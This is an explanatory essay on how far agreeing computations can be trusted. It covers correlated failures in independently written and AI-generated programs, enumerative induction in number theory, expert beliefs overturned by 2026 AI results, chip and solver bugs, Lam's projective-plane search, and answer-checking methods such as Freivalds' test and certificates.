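Two programs can fail together more often than independence predicts even if their programmers never communicate or make the same mistake. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on half of them at random, and neither fails on anything else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of inputs, so independence predicts that both fail on 0.0025%. But both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25% of all inputs, 100 times as many as predicted. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*,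 reports that a theoretical analysis from 1985 reached this general conclusion. According to a later analysis, different development methods could make different inputs hard, in which case programs might fail together less often than independence predicts.

Bishop also found a reason the missile program may have been close to a worst case. Many of its outputs are true if any one of several conditions is true. A mistake about one condition then changes the output only when all the others are false. Unrelated mistakes in two programs will therefore show up on the same inputs, because no mistake can show up on any others. By his analysis, this alone could multiply joint failures by ten or a hundred. The problem is worst for tools that reduce a long calculation to a yes or no.

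Advocates of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Others doubted that student programmers were a fair test. But later experiments also found common faults. In a NASA study, voting among three programs reduced the failure rate of a single program by a factor of only four on average, compared with about 13 in a flight-control project with more careful procedures. According to *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016), however, a 2003 study claimed that independently developed versions fail independently.

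Testing can make the remaining errors more alike. Bishop describes an experiment on reactor software in which all the teams worked from the same specification. Gaps and ambiguities in it caused 12 of the first 104 faults, but the specification had caused 10 of the 18 faults left after testing. Testers easily find ordinary slips but can miss a misunderstanding they share.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. Of the 69 programs requested from 23 models in three programming languages, 48 passed the 200 screening tests. On the million main tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, against 115 expected. Most of these failures had one cause. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle through all three points,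 which isn't always the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the model or the programming language often made no difference, and more than a hundred pairs of programs failed on exactly the same tests.

Voting still helped, as single programs failed on an average of 387 tests in a million and groups of three failed on 131. Ron and colleagues take this as strong support for the method. But if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have averaged about 0.3 failures, a reduction of more than a thousandfold instead of threefold. One very bad program also caused over half of all the single-program failures, and much of the gain came from outvoting it.

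*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of tasks, with 224 contest problems and twelve models, most of them small or older. A vote among five programs got 91% of problems fully right, compared with 88% for single programs. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have given, and the share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Programs failed together more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed values.

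Multiplying Bayes factors for two programs is therefore justified only with evidence about how they fail together, and gathering that evidence takes many test questions. To be 95% confident that two tools share a failure on fewer than 1 question in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 representative questions with known answers and no shared failure on any of them. For fewer than 1 in a million, the tester needs about 3 million. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates required of life-critical systems.

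### Surprising results

The odds before the report matter as much as the Bayes factor. If a claim starts at odds of 1 to 10,000, a yes from a tool with a Bayes factor of 99 leaves it just under 1% likely. A yes from each of two such tools brings it to nearly even odds if the tools are independent, but to only about 8% if they share the fault from the earlier example. A very surprising result therefore needs a better tool, or a second one that can't fail in the same way.

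For one exponent of about 10 million, GIMPS estimates the chance that the corresponding Mersenne number is prime at 1 in 91,623. If a bug made 1 run in a million report "prime" for a number that isn't, the odds that a number reported as prime really was prime would be only about 11 to 1. GIMPS therefore repeats the test several times, on different hardware and with different software, before it announces a prime.

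Turing gives an example in which the evidence outweighs a very low prior probability. Three messages in an unknown cipher all have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th. He guesses that the chance of a rule requiring this is 1 in 5 million. Without a rule, a given pair of letters would appear in a given place 1 time in 676, so three matches have a Bayes factor of 676 × 676 × 676, or about 309 million. This makes the odds about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. The evidence is strong because the match is so specific, as it is when two tools return the same number.

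He then warns that the argument is partly fallacious, because it allows only two possibilities, a fixed rule or pure chance. The letters might be fixed for that day only, for example, or stand for a common pair such as TH. Similarly, people often leave a common fault out of the calculation because they haven't thought of it.

### Typing errors and the cost of another check

The person using the tools can also be the common fault. Suppose Ruth misreads 467 as 461 on a smudged note and types it into two excellent calculators. Both will give 340,218, which is correct for 461 but not for 467. If she makes a slip like this once in 200 questions, her odds of being right can't rise above 199 to 1, however many calculators she uses, as long as she relies on the same reading. She would do better to ask someone else to read the note and type in the numbers.

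A rough check by hand helps too, but it doesn't catch everything. When Ruth typed 457 by mistake, the wrong product still ended in 6 and lay within the range she had estimated.

Another check is worth making if the effort is smaller than the loss it can be expected to prevent. GIMPS applies this rule when it looks for small factors of a number before running a full test. It continues the search only while the time spent is less than the chance of finding a factor multiplied by the time the full test would take.

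Suppose Ruth would lose $500 by acting on a "yes" that is wrong. At odds of 99 to 1, she has a 1% chance of being wrong, so her expected loss is $5. A second tool that catches nearly all errors is therefore worth almost $5 to her. If the two tools agree and are independent, her expected loss falls to about 5 cents, and she can reasonably stop checking.

If the first two tools share the fault, her expected loss is still about 56 cents. A third tool with the same fault would be worth about 5 cents to her, because it can catch only errors that the fault doesn't cause. A third tool without the fault would be worth about 56 cents, even if it were no more accurate on average.

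## Checked cases as evidence for a general claim

Many mathematical claims cover infinitely many numbers, so a computer cannot check every case. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (10 is 3 + 7). A computer search has confirmed it for every even number up to about 4 × 10^18, or 4 billion billion.

A second program could help address doubts about whether the search ran correctly, but even a flawless search doesn't show whether the claim holds beyond the last number checked. Philosophers call the inference from checked cases to all cases enumerative induction.

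Sometimes a theorem covers all the cases that computers haven't checked. In the 1930s Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes, but an early estimate of the threshold had nearly seven million digits. In 2013 Harald Helfgott proved the claim for all odd numbers above 10^27, and computers had already checked the smaller ones, from 7 up. Those checks are part of the proof of the full claim, so a bug in them would leave a gap in it. Without such a theorem, the main doubt is about the unchecked numbers, and a more reliable computer doesn't reduce that doubt.

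### Patterns that failed late

In 1919 George Pólya counted the prime factors of whole numbers, including repeats, so that 12, or 2 × 2 × 3, has three. Of the numbers from 1 to 10, five have an odd count and five have an even one, including 1, which has zero prime factors. As Baker recounts in *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics*, Pólya found that at least half the numbers had an odd count wherever he stopped, up to 1,500, and he conjectured that this always holds. In 1958 Haselgrove proved that it fails somewhere below a certain 362-digit number. Lehman found a counterexample two years later, and in 1980 Tanaka showed that the smallest is 906,150,257, which is about 600,000 times as far as Pólya checked.

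Franz Mertens made a similar conjecture in 1897, based on a table that went up to 10,000. His conjecture covers only numbers that aren't divisible by a square larger than 1, which excludes numbers such as 12 and 18. He conjectured that, among the numbers it covers up to n, the count with an even number of prime factors and the count with an odd number never differ by more than the square root of n. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved this in 1985, but their proof doesn't identify any n for which it fails.

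The third example is the logarithmic integral, a formula that estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. Up to a million, it gives about 78,627, while the true count is 78,498. The formula was too high in every case anyone had checked, but J. E. Littlewood proved in the 1910s that it is sometimes too low. This first happens at or before about 1.4 × 10^316 (Paseau 2021, *Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias*), a bound far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, which is about 10^80.

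Littlewood's proof also suggests why the failure comes so late. The formula's error fluctuates around an average excess, and the fluctuations eventually exceed it. But relative to that excess, they grow only about as fast as the logarithm of the logarithm of the logarithm of x, which is 1.1 when x is a billion and only 1.9 when x is 10^316. A search up to a billion billion covers very little of that growth.

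Other patterns have held. The Riemann hypothesis is that all solutions of a certain kind to an equation connected with the primes lie on one vertical line. Computers had checked more than 12 trillion of these solutions, and all were on the line, according to *Levent Alpöge's AI-assisted Riemann proof claim* (2026). On 20 November 2026 Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which independent mathematicians ran through several checkers, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

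These examples don't give a success rate for enumerative induction. Books discuss Pólya's conjecture because it failed so late, and they usually leave out conjectures that fail early, such as "every odd number is prime or a square", which holds up to 13 and fails at 15.

### Why a million more cases may add almost nothing

Suppose Ruth thinks a claim about all whole numbers is 50% likely to be true. If it is false, she thinks the first counterexample is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 1,000. A computer then checks every number with up to six digits, almost a million cases, and finds no counterexample. This rules out 6 of the 1,000 possible lengths, so her confidence rises to 50.15%.

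Checking every number with up to nine digits would bring her confidence to 50.23%. Checking a million more would cover 1/9,000 of the ten-digit numbers and raise her confidence by about three millionths of a percentage point. The first million raised it more than 50,000 times as much. Doubts about the computer hardly matter here, since a 1% chance that the whole nine-digit search was worthless would lower her confidence by only about 0.002 percentage points.

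These figures depend heavily on where Ruth expects a counterexample to be. If she thought the first one could have at most 20 digits, the nine-digit search would raise her confidence to 65%. If she thought it was 99.9% likely to have at most 18 digits, searching all those numbers would raise her confidence from 50% to 99.9%. She can't determine from the search which of these expectations is reasonable.

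Confidence must eventually grow more slowly as checked cases accumulate, whatever the person checking them expects. Paseau points out that confidence can't rise above 100%, so if each new case adds something, then for any positive amount there is a point after which all the later cases together add less than that amount.

### Whether small numbers are a fair sample

The philosopher Gottlob Frege argued in 1884 that induction suits numbers badly, because position in the number series matters in a way that position in space does not. Primes and squares, for instance, become rarer as numbers grow. Alan Baker built on this in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?* (2007), arguing that people can check only numbers small enough to write down, which are an infinitely small and unrepresentative part of all numbers. He concluded that checked cases on their own give no support to a general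 claim.

Critics reply that every raven anyone has seen was also close to us in space and time, yet we still infer that ravens are black. Baker answers that we have no prior reason to think closeness to us affects a raven's colour, but we know that a number's size affects its properties.

Paseau separates three versions of the worry by comparing it to a vaccine trial in which all the subjects are under 10. One critic wants the oldest subjects available, another thinks that young children are unusual, and a third wants a mixture of ages. Paseau argues that only the third complaint, when applied to numbers, fits comfortably with probability theory. Suppose someone is 70% confident of a claim and thinks that checking all the small numbers would raise this only to 70.1%. If the remaining numbers are divided into infinitely many blocks of the same length, at most 248 blocks can be more likely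 than the small numbers to contain a counterexample, because with 249 the confidence in the whole claim would have to be below 70%. The small numbers are therefore among the most likely to contain a counterexample, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they are an unusually easy test. The third critic can accept this and say that any single block is a weak test.

This argument requires a starting confidence above zero. A person who starts at zero will stay there however many cases the computer checks.

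Baker has since reversed his conclusion. He still thinks small numbers are unrepresentative, but he now thinks this makes them better evidence. If 1,000 professional athletes all fall within a proposed limit on human strength, that supports the limit more than 1,000 people chosen at random would. Similarly, the numbers up to 1,000 include the smallest example of nearly every important property, as well as rare combinations of properties, so a false claim has many chances to fail among them. For example, 144 is the only number above 1 that is both a square and a Fibonacci number (each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it). Baker adds that mathematicians rarely sample larger numbers at random, even when they easily could.

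His argument works well for claims that would fail because of something special about a particular number, but less well for the three famous failures, which all concern running totals. The number 906,150,257 is where a total that depends on all the smaller numbers first crosses the halfway mark, and there is nothing special about the number itself. Baker correctly replies to the Pólya example that evidence can support a claim that turns out to be false, but this doesn't help anyone recognise the next such claim.

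### When a model of the primes predicts the cases

Mathematicians often have a reason to expect counterexamples early or late, and that reason can matter more than the number of cases checked. For claims about primes, it usually comes from treating primes as if they were scattered at random.

Near a million, about 1 number in 14 is prime. A million can be written as the sum of two whole numbers in 500,000 ways, so if each number has a 1 in 14 chance of being prime, about 2,500 of these pairs should consist of two primes. The two numbers are always both odd or both even, and correcting for that doubles the estimate to about 5,100. The true count is 5,402.

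The count also tends to grow. It is 6 for the number 100 and 127 for 10,000, and near 4 × 10^18 the model predicts about two million billion pairs. For Goldbach's conjecture to fail beyond that point, some even number would have to have none of the pairs the model predicts. If the model is even roughly right, nearly all the risk of a counterexample was among the small numbers, which the computer has checked. Even in 2007, Baker accepted that such considerations could support the conjecture. The checks test the model too, and a count near 5,100 is much more specific evidence for it than another confirmation that at least one pair exists.

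Similar reasoning should have made people suspicious of Mertens' conjecture. If odd and even counts came up like heads and tails, the difference between them would eventually exceed the square root of n. The Riemann hypothesis amounts to a slightly looser limit on the same difference, and coin tosses would almost certainly stay within that limit in the long run. The coin model therefore predicts that Mertens' conjecture is false and the Riemann hypothesis is true. It is a poor guide to when Mertens' conjecture fails, though, because the actual difference stays within the square root of n for far longer than coin tosses normally would.

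Random models can conflict with other arguments or be wrong. A rough argument favoured Pólya's conjecture, since every prime has an odd number of prime factors and the other numbers seemed equally likely to have an odd or even number. But the conjecture also implied exact relations among the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians thought unlikely. Helmut Maier proved in 1985 that the random model of the primes gives the wrong number of primes in some short intervals.

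For some claims, the risk of a counterexample grows as the numbers get larger. Larger numbers can be written as a sum of two positive cubes in more ways, so it would be rash to conclude from small cases that no number can be written this way in three ways. The smallest counterexample is 87,539,319.

### What experts believed before 2026

Experts also strongly believe some claims that nobody can test one number at a time. Some of these are hardness assumptions, which say that no method can solve a certain problem quickly. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch wrote down his reasons for believing three of them about two years before he published the notes in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), and by the time he published, AI systems had refuted all three. His first reason each time was that many people had looked for a faster method without finding one, which he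 thought worth noting but not mathematical evidence.

The best known was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, from 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the version of the satisfiability problem in which each "or" joins three variables or their negations. Under the hypothesis, the worst-case time to solve 3-SAT grows exponentially, as if each extra variable multiplied it by at least some fixed factor above 1. In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for which this factor shrinks towards 1 as the formula grows, though extremely slowly. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) points out that many other hardness results relied on the hypothesis and have lost this support, but may still be true.

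The other two assumptions failed by tiny margins. One was that the time needed to find three numbers in a list that add up to zero grows essentially as the square of the list's length. Anthropic's method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a billion numbers, that saves less than 2% of the work, even ignoring the method's overheads. The result gives no reason to doubt the weaker claim that no method could be much faster.

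Experts were further off about matrix multiplication, which combines two square grids of numbers into a third. The ordinary method takes about n^3 steps for grids with n rows. By August 2026 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371, and most experts expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2, according to IFLScience. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) attributed opinions about this to "a sense of how the world should be". OpenAI reached 2.25 in October and proved in November that no method can do better. Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that he had thought 2.25 might be the final answer, but it never occurred to him that anyone would prove it.

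Failed attempts, like small numbers, can be too alike to count as independent evidence. The people who made them had similar training and tried related ideas, so the hundredth failure may add very little to the first ten. Someone who was 99% sure of each of Gasarch's three assumptions, and treated them as independent, would have put the chance of all three failing at one in a million. All three did fail, so either 99% was too high or the assumptions weren't independent, and probably both.

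It doesn't follow that experts are usually wrong. Suppose experts hold 1,000 unproved beliefs, each with 95% confidence, and are perfectly calibrated, meaning that 95% of those beliefs are true. If AI systems settle 200 of them at random, about 10 will turn out to be false. The false ones will get most of the attention, and a reader who hears only about them will badly underestimate the experts. Most mathematicians believed the Riemann hypothesis, and it was true. Gasarch also believed the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that even rough solutions to certain puzzles are hard to find, and OpenAI proved it. He therefore scores himself "1-for-4".

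The problems that get settled aren't a random sample of open problems. A proof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would also have proved that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. Refuting the hypothesis required only one fast enough algorithm. So if it was going to be settled soon, it was much more likely to be refuted than proved, even for someone who thought it was probably true.

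Experts can also be right about a claim but wrong about when someone will settle it. In Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch recalls predicting in 2006 that someone would prove the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011. In January 2026 he expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years, but it took months.

P versus NP is still open, and Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), doesn't expect AI to settle it soon. But the Exponential Time Hypothesis implies P ≠ NP, so its refutation in October should make people less confident that P ≠ NP. Suppose someone was 97% sure that P ≠ NP and 90% sure of the hypothesis. The remaining 10% was split between a 7% chance that the hypothesis was false but P ≠ NP, and a 3% chance that P = NP. Learning that the hypothesis is false should lower their confidence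 in P ≠ NP to 70%. To end up at 97% with the same initial confidence in the hypothesis, they would have needed to start at 99.7%.

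## Calculators and solvers: how they err and how answers can carry their own check

The error rates in Ruth's examples were invented, but engineers and mathematicians have measured some real ones for chips and solvers. The best-known came to light because a mathematician was adding up fractions.

### The Pentium division bug

Thomas Nicely was counting twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2) and adding up their reciprocals, 1/11 + 1/13 and so on. He ran the program on several computers and compared the results. Nicely (2011) recounts in *Pentium FDIV flaw* that in June 1994 one of his counts of primes disagreed with a published value. He spent the summer looking for mistakes in his own code and found a bug in his compiler. In October, after dealing with that bug, he noticed that computers with Intel's new Pentium chip and the older 486 chip gave different sums. He traced the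 difference to a single pair, 824,633,702,441 and 824,633,702,443, whose reciprocals the Pentium computed incorrectly.

He needed almost two more weeks to be sure the chip was at fault. He tried another programming language, a spreadsheet, a colleague's Pentium with a different motherboard, and a Pentium on display in an office-supply shop. All the Pentiums made the same mistake and the 486s did not. The Pentium looked up values in a table when it divided, and five cells of the table were blank. Intel announced a recall that December and put the cost at $475 million.

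Intel estimated that the chip got about 1 in 8.77 billion random divisions wrong. IBM objected that numbers in spreadsheets aren't random and could trigger the error thousands or millions of times more often. Nicely thought Intel was closer to the truth, since roughly a million people had used Pentiums for over a year without noticing anything. But the average rate didn't help him, because the chip got 1 divided by 824,633,702,441 wrong every time, and a second Pentium would have given the same wrong answer.

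The flawed chip gives 1.33374 for 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727, but the correct answer is 1.33382. The user can detect the error by multiplying the chip's result by 3,145,727 and subtracting the product from 4,195,835. The difference should be 0, but the flawed chip gives 256. The flawed chip can run this check itself because the flaw didn't affect multiplication.

Thomas Nicely guessed that a wrong result on a Pentium was still 1,000 to 1,000,000 times more likely to come from software than from the chip. He later found more than fifty other machine errors, many of them from faulty memory. In several cases he suspected an error only because a second machine gave a different result.

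### Wrong determinants

A determinant is a single number calculated from a square grid of numbers. For a grid with rows (a, b) and (c, d), it is ad − bc. In *Misfortunes of a mathematicians' trio using Computer Algebra Systems*, Durán, Pérez and Varona (2013) describe searching for counterexamples to their own conjecture by computing determinants of grids of large whole numbers, which rules out rounding errors. One of them found apparent counterexamples using Mathematica, but another checked them in Maple and found that they weren't. The three began to suspect Mathematica when it also produced "counterexamples" to a theorem that other mathematicians had proved half a century earlier, and when the same input gave different outputs.

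They then built a 14 × 14 grid to demonstrate the bug. Mathematica gave about −3.3 × 10^9768 the first time and about −8.2 × 10^9768 the second time for the same grid. Maple and Sage both gave about 2.0 × 10^9762, which is positive and over a million times smaller in magnitude. The bug had been in Mathematica since version 8, released in November 2010. Nobody has published how often it occurs, and the trio could not work out which numbers triggered it.

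*Beyond the black box* (Demeyer, Stein and Whitcher, 2016) replies to the complaint that users of commercial systems can't inspect the code. It gives an example from the open-source system SageMath, which used to stall on determinants of matrices larger than 50 × 50. The paper connects the stalling with the point at which the code switched to a different method.

A user can test a determinant without seeing any code. The user replaces each entry of the matrix with its remainder after division by 101, then computes the determinant of the new matrix, which is a much smaller calculation. If the original answer is right, both determinants leave the same remainder when divided by 101. A wrong answer unrelated to the right one would pass about 1 time in 101, and repeating the test with 103 would cut that to about 1 in 10,000.

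### Processors that err without warning

A silent error is a wrong result in the normal format with no error message. Every Pentium had the same flaw in its design, but most silent errors in today's data centres come from manufacturing defects, which vary from chip to chip.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested over a million processors at Alibaba Cloud over 32 months and found that 361 per million gave silent errors. About nine-tenths of these did so before they went into service. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report a higher rate at Google, about 1,000 per million. Google's rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million across eleven kinds of machine, with no clear improvement in newer ones. The typical faulty processor returned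 a wrong output about once every 1,200 hours of testing.

On these figures, a one-hour calculation on a randomly chosen chip has roughly a one in a million chance of a silent error. That risk hardly matters to Ruth, but a search that keeps 1,000 such chips busy for 51 days would produce about one silent error on average, unless the operators had already removed the faulty chips.

Repeating the work on a different machine is a good defence, since the second chip is unlikely to have the same defect. Repeating it on the same chip also works surprisingly well. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, found that a defective processor can give different results for the same instruction and inputs, depending on what else the chip is doing. They modified ordinary programs to carry out instructions twice and compare the results, which caught 39% more faulty servers than checking the programs'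 final outputs. Of the 100 faulty servers they studied, only one made errors in tests of a single instruction, so passing a brief self-test is weak evidence that a chip is sound.

### Solvers that return the wrong verdict

Programmers look for bugs in solvers by fuzzing, which means running them on huge numbers of machine-made inputs. Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *On the Unusual Effectiveness of Type-Aware Operator Mutations for Testing SMT Solvers*, took existing formulas, swapped one operation for another, such as "=" for ">", and gave the result to two solvers, Z3 and CVC4. If one returned "sat" (the formula has a solution) and the other "unsat" (it has none), one of them had to be wrong. In a year they found 819 confirmed bugs, including 184 soundness bugs, in which a solver returns "sat" when the right answer is "unsat" or the reverse. In the years before anyone fuzzed these solvers,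 people had reported fewer than 200 soundness bugs in the two combined.

Later testing campaigns found fewer bugs. *Once4All* (2025) describes testing Z3 and cvc5, the successor to CVC4, on about ten million formulas and finding 43 confirmed bugs. Most were crashes and only about four were soundness bugs, but three of the Z3 bugs were over six years old. None of these counts gives an error rate for ordinary use, because the test formulas are deliberately strange. Many of the remaining bugs appear only under unusual settings. For example, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (November 2026) reported that with certain non-default options, Z3 returns "unsat" for some whole-number division problems that have solutions.

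How much harm a bug does depends on the answer it corrupts. Winterer and colleagues asked CVC4 for two numbers whose product is 1, and it returned −3/2 and −1/2. Multiplying them gives 3/4, which exposes the error. *Agent-Guided Configuration Tuning for SMT Solvers* (2026) describes an AI agent that searched for faster solver settings, some of which produced wrong solutions in 6,661 runs. The test software caught these errors by substituting each solution into its formula, and it rejected the settings. This check cannot catch a wrong "unsat", the answer that no solution exists, because there is nothing to substitute.

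### The projective plane of order ten

The most famous negative result from a computer search concerns finite projective planes, in which every two points lie on exactly one common line and every two lines meet in exactly one point. In a plane of order n, each line has n + 1 points, and there are n² + n + 1 points in all. The plane of order 2, for example, has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. Planes of order 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 also exist, and a theorem from 1949 rules out order 6. A plane of order 10 would have 111 points and 111 lines, but no theorem settles whether one exists.

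Such a plane amounts to a grid of 0s and 1s with a row for each line, a column for each point, and a 1 wherever the point is on the line. Each row has eleven 1s. No four 1s can form the corners of a rectangle, because then two lines would share two points. There are far too many grids to try them all.

Around 1970 Edward Assmus and others found a way to reduce the problem. Adding rows of the grid together, with the rule that 1 + 1 = 0, gives new rows called codewords. The numbers of codewords with exactly twelve, fifteen and sixteen 1s determine how many have nineteen. If there are none of the first three kinds, there must be exactly 24,675 with nineteen. So showing by computer that no plane contains any of the four kinds would prove that no plane exists. By the mid-1980s searches had ruled out the first three kinds. Clement Lam and his colleagues ran the largest search, for codewords with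 nineteen 1s, which took about two years on one computer and three months on a Cray-1A supercomputer. In December 1988 newspapers reported that the plane does not exist.

Lam was more careful, calling it "only an experimental result" in *Is This Really the End?* The Cray reportedly made about one undetected memory error per thousand hours, so he expected two or three during the search, and any of them could have made the program skip the branch that led to a plane. His team found one such error by chance when they reran some cases after a hardware fault and got a different count.

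He then estimated the chance that such errors had hidden a plane. The search began from about half a million different partial grids. If a plane existed and only one of these led to it, a random error would have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of hitting that one, and three errors would have about a 6 in a million chance. But the plane would contain 24,675 codewords with nineteen 1s, each of which leads to a partial grid. Mathematicians had shown that the plane could have no symmetries, so these partial grids would probably not all be the same. If even two were different, the three errors would have to hit both to hide the plane, and the chance of that is about 1 in 40 billion.

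The argument is good, but it covers only random hardware errors. A mistake in the program could produce wrong results for thousands of partial grids at once. Lam knew how easy such mistakes are to make and wrote that the result "desperately needs an independent verification".

It got one in 2011, when Roy wrote new code, ran it on desktop computers and also found no plane. In *A SAT-based Resolution of Lam's Problem*, Bright, Cheung and colleagues (2020) repeated the search with SAT solvers. They found no plane either, but some of their intermediate counts differed from Lam's. They could compare counts for 45 families of partial grids, and eight differed. The totals were still close, 639,624 for Lam and 639,075 for the recheck, because the differences partly cancelled. In one family Lam had 662 grids and the recheck found 168. Extra grids are harmless if they are only duplicates. But in another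 family Lam had 5,958 and the recheck found 8,040. If his program searched only the grids it counted, it missed at least 2,082 of them, about 700 times as many as three memory errors would have spoiled. Nobody can find out what happened, because the old code and data are gone.

Roy's total differed from both of the others. His search also appeared to show a stronger result, that a certain 51-column piece of a plane can't exist. But the SAT solver found one, as Bright explains in *Can We Trust the Machine?* (2026).

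So two flawed searches both gave what is almost certainly the right answer. Lam's reasoning helps explain why, since a program that skips some partial grids is still unlikely to miss a plane that can be reached from many of them. But the two matching negative results were weaker evidence than they seemed, and only a comparison of the intermediate counts revealed this.

### Checking the answer instead of the program

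Testing a program more thoroughly, or writing a second one, makes the next answer more likely to be right, but checking the answer itself often takes less work.

Ruth can do this with remainders. Divided by 11, 738 leaves remainder 1 and 467 leaves 5, so their product must leave 1 × 5 = 5. Her answer, 344,646, does leave 5. When she typed 457 by mistake, the calculator displayed 337,266, which has the right last digit and a plausible size but leaves 6, so this check would have caught the error. Because the check uses the numbers in the original question, it can catch her mistakes as well as the calculator's.

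In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a check of this kind for multiplying square matrices, which are square grids of numbers. Take a matrix A with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a matrix B with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Each entry of their product combines a row of A with a column of B. The top left entry is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and the full product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a tool instead returns a matrix C with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), where the bottom right entry is wrong.

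The test goes as follows.

1. Toss a coin for each column, and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Suppose both coins land heads, which gives (1, 1).
2. Multiply B by these numbers. The first row gives 5 × 1 + 6 × 1 = 11 and the second gives 7 + 8 = 15.
3. Multiply A by the result. The first row gives 1 × 11 + 2 × 15 = 41 and the second gives 3 × 11 + 4 × 15 = 93.
4. Multiply C by the original coin numbers. This gives 19 + 22 = 41 and 43 + 51 = 94.
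5. Compare. If C were the product of A and B, steps 3 and 4 would give the same numbers. Since 93 is not 94, C is wrong.

The outcome depends on the coins:

| Coins | From A and B | From C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | passes |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | passes |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | caught |
| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | caught |

The test catches this error half the time, and it catches any other wrong answer at least that often. Once every coin has landed except the one for a wrong entry's column, the gap between the two sides differs between heads and tails by the size of the error, so it can't be zero for both. A wrong answer therefore has at most a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round, and at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing 20. A correct answer always passes, so 20 passes have a Bayes factor of at least about a million in favor of correctness.

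Unlike the error rates of Intel or Alibaba, this figure holds for every possible wrong answer, whatever went wrong inside the tool, and doesn't depend on an estimate of how often the tool errs. The user has to toss the coins after the tool has returned its answer, because a tool with advance access to a result of 1, 0 could put anything in the second column without failing the check.

The test also takes little computation. For grids with 1,000 rows, the ordinary way to multiply takes a billion multiplications, while 20 rounds of the test take about 60 million. For grids with n rows, the number of steps in the test grows as n². OpenAI's proof of November 2026 set an upper limit on the steps needed to multiply grids, and also showed that the steps for any method must grow at least about as fast as n^2.25. The test therefore takes fewer steps than any method of multiplying when the grids are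 large enough.

Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned the idea into a general method, program checking, in the late 1980s. A program checker tests one answer at a time. It accepts the answer if the program is always right, and it almost certainly rejects a wrong answer, however reliable the program is on other questions. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be faster than any program that solves the problem, so that it couldn't just be a second solver, which might have the same fault.

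A program checker can put further questions to the program it is checking. Suppose a program decides whether two networks of dots and lines are the same network drawn differently. If it returns "same", the checker can use more questions to find which dot corresponds to which, and then easily compare the lines. The answer "different" is harder to check. The checker tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks, scrambles the drawing, and asks whether the result is the same network as the first. If the two networks are different, a correct program will always give the answer that fits the coin. If they are the same, the scrambled drawing contains no trace of which one it came from, so the program's answer will fit the coin only by chance, and the checker will detect the error half the time, as in Freivalds' test.

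### Answers that come with certificates

A certifying algorithm makes the user's job easier still by returning a certificate with every answer. Suppose a host wants to seat guests at two tables so that nobody shares a table with someone they have quarrelled with. If this is possible, the program returns a seating plan, which the host can check against each quarrel. If it isn't, the program returns a ring with an odd number of guests, each of whom has quarrelled with the next. For example, Ann has quarrelled with Bob, Bob with Carl, and Carl with Ann. Guests around the ring would have to alternate between the tables, which can't work for an odd number. A theorem guarantees that there is always either a plan or such a ring.

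SAT solvers can't offer anything as short when they return "unsatisfiable". Their certificate is a refutation, a list of steps that ends in a contradiction. Take four conditions that can't all be true:

- A or B
- A or not B
- not A or B
- not A or not B

The certificate needs only one line, "A". The checker first sets A to false. The first condition then forces B to be true and the second forces it to be false, which is a contradiction, so A must be true. The checker adds "A" to the list. Now the third condition forces B to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, so there is no solution. The solver may have tried many dead ends before it found this line, but the checker only follows forced steps.

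Real certificates have vast numbers of lines, as does the 200-terabyte proof about splitting the numbers up to 7,825 into two groups. Heule, Kullmann and Marek found it in about two days on 800 processor cores, as they report in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (2016). Their formula has a variable for each number, which is true if the number goes in the first group. For each Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, one condition prevents all three variables from being true and another prevents all three from being false.

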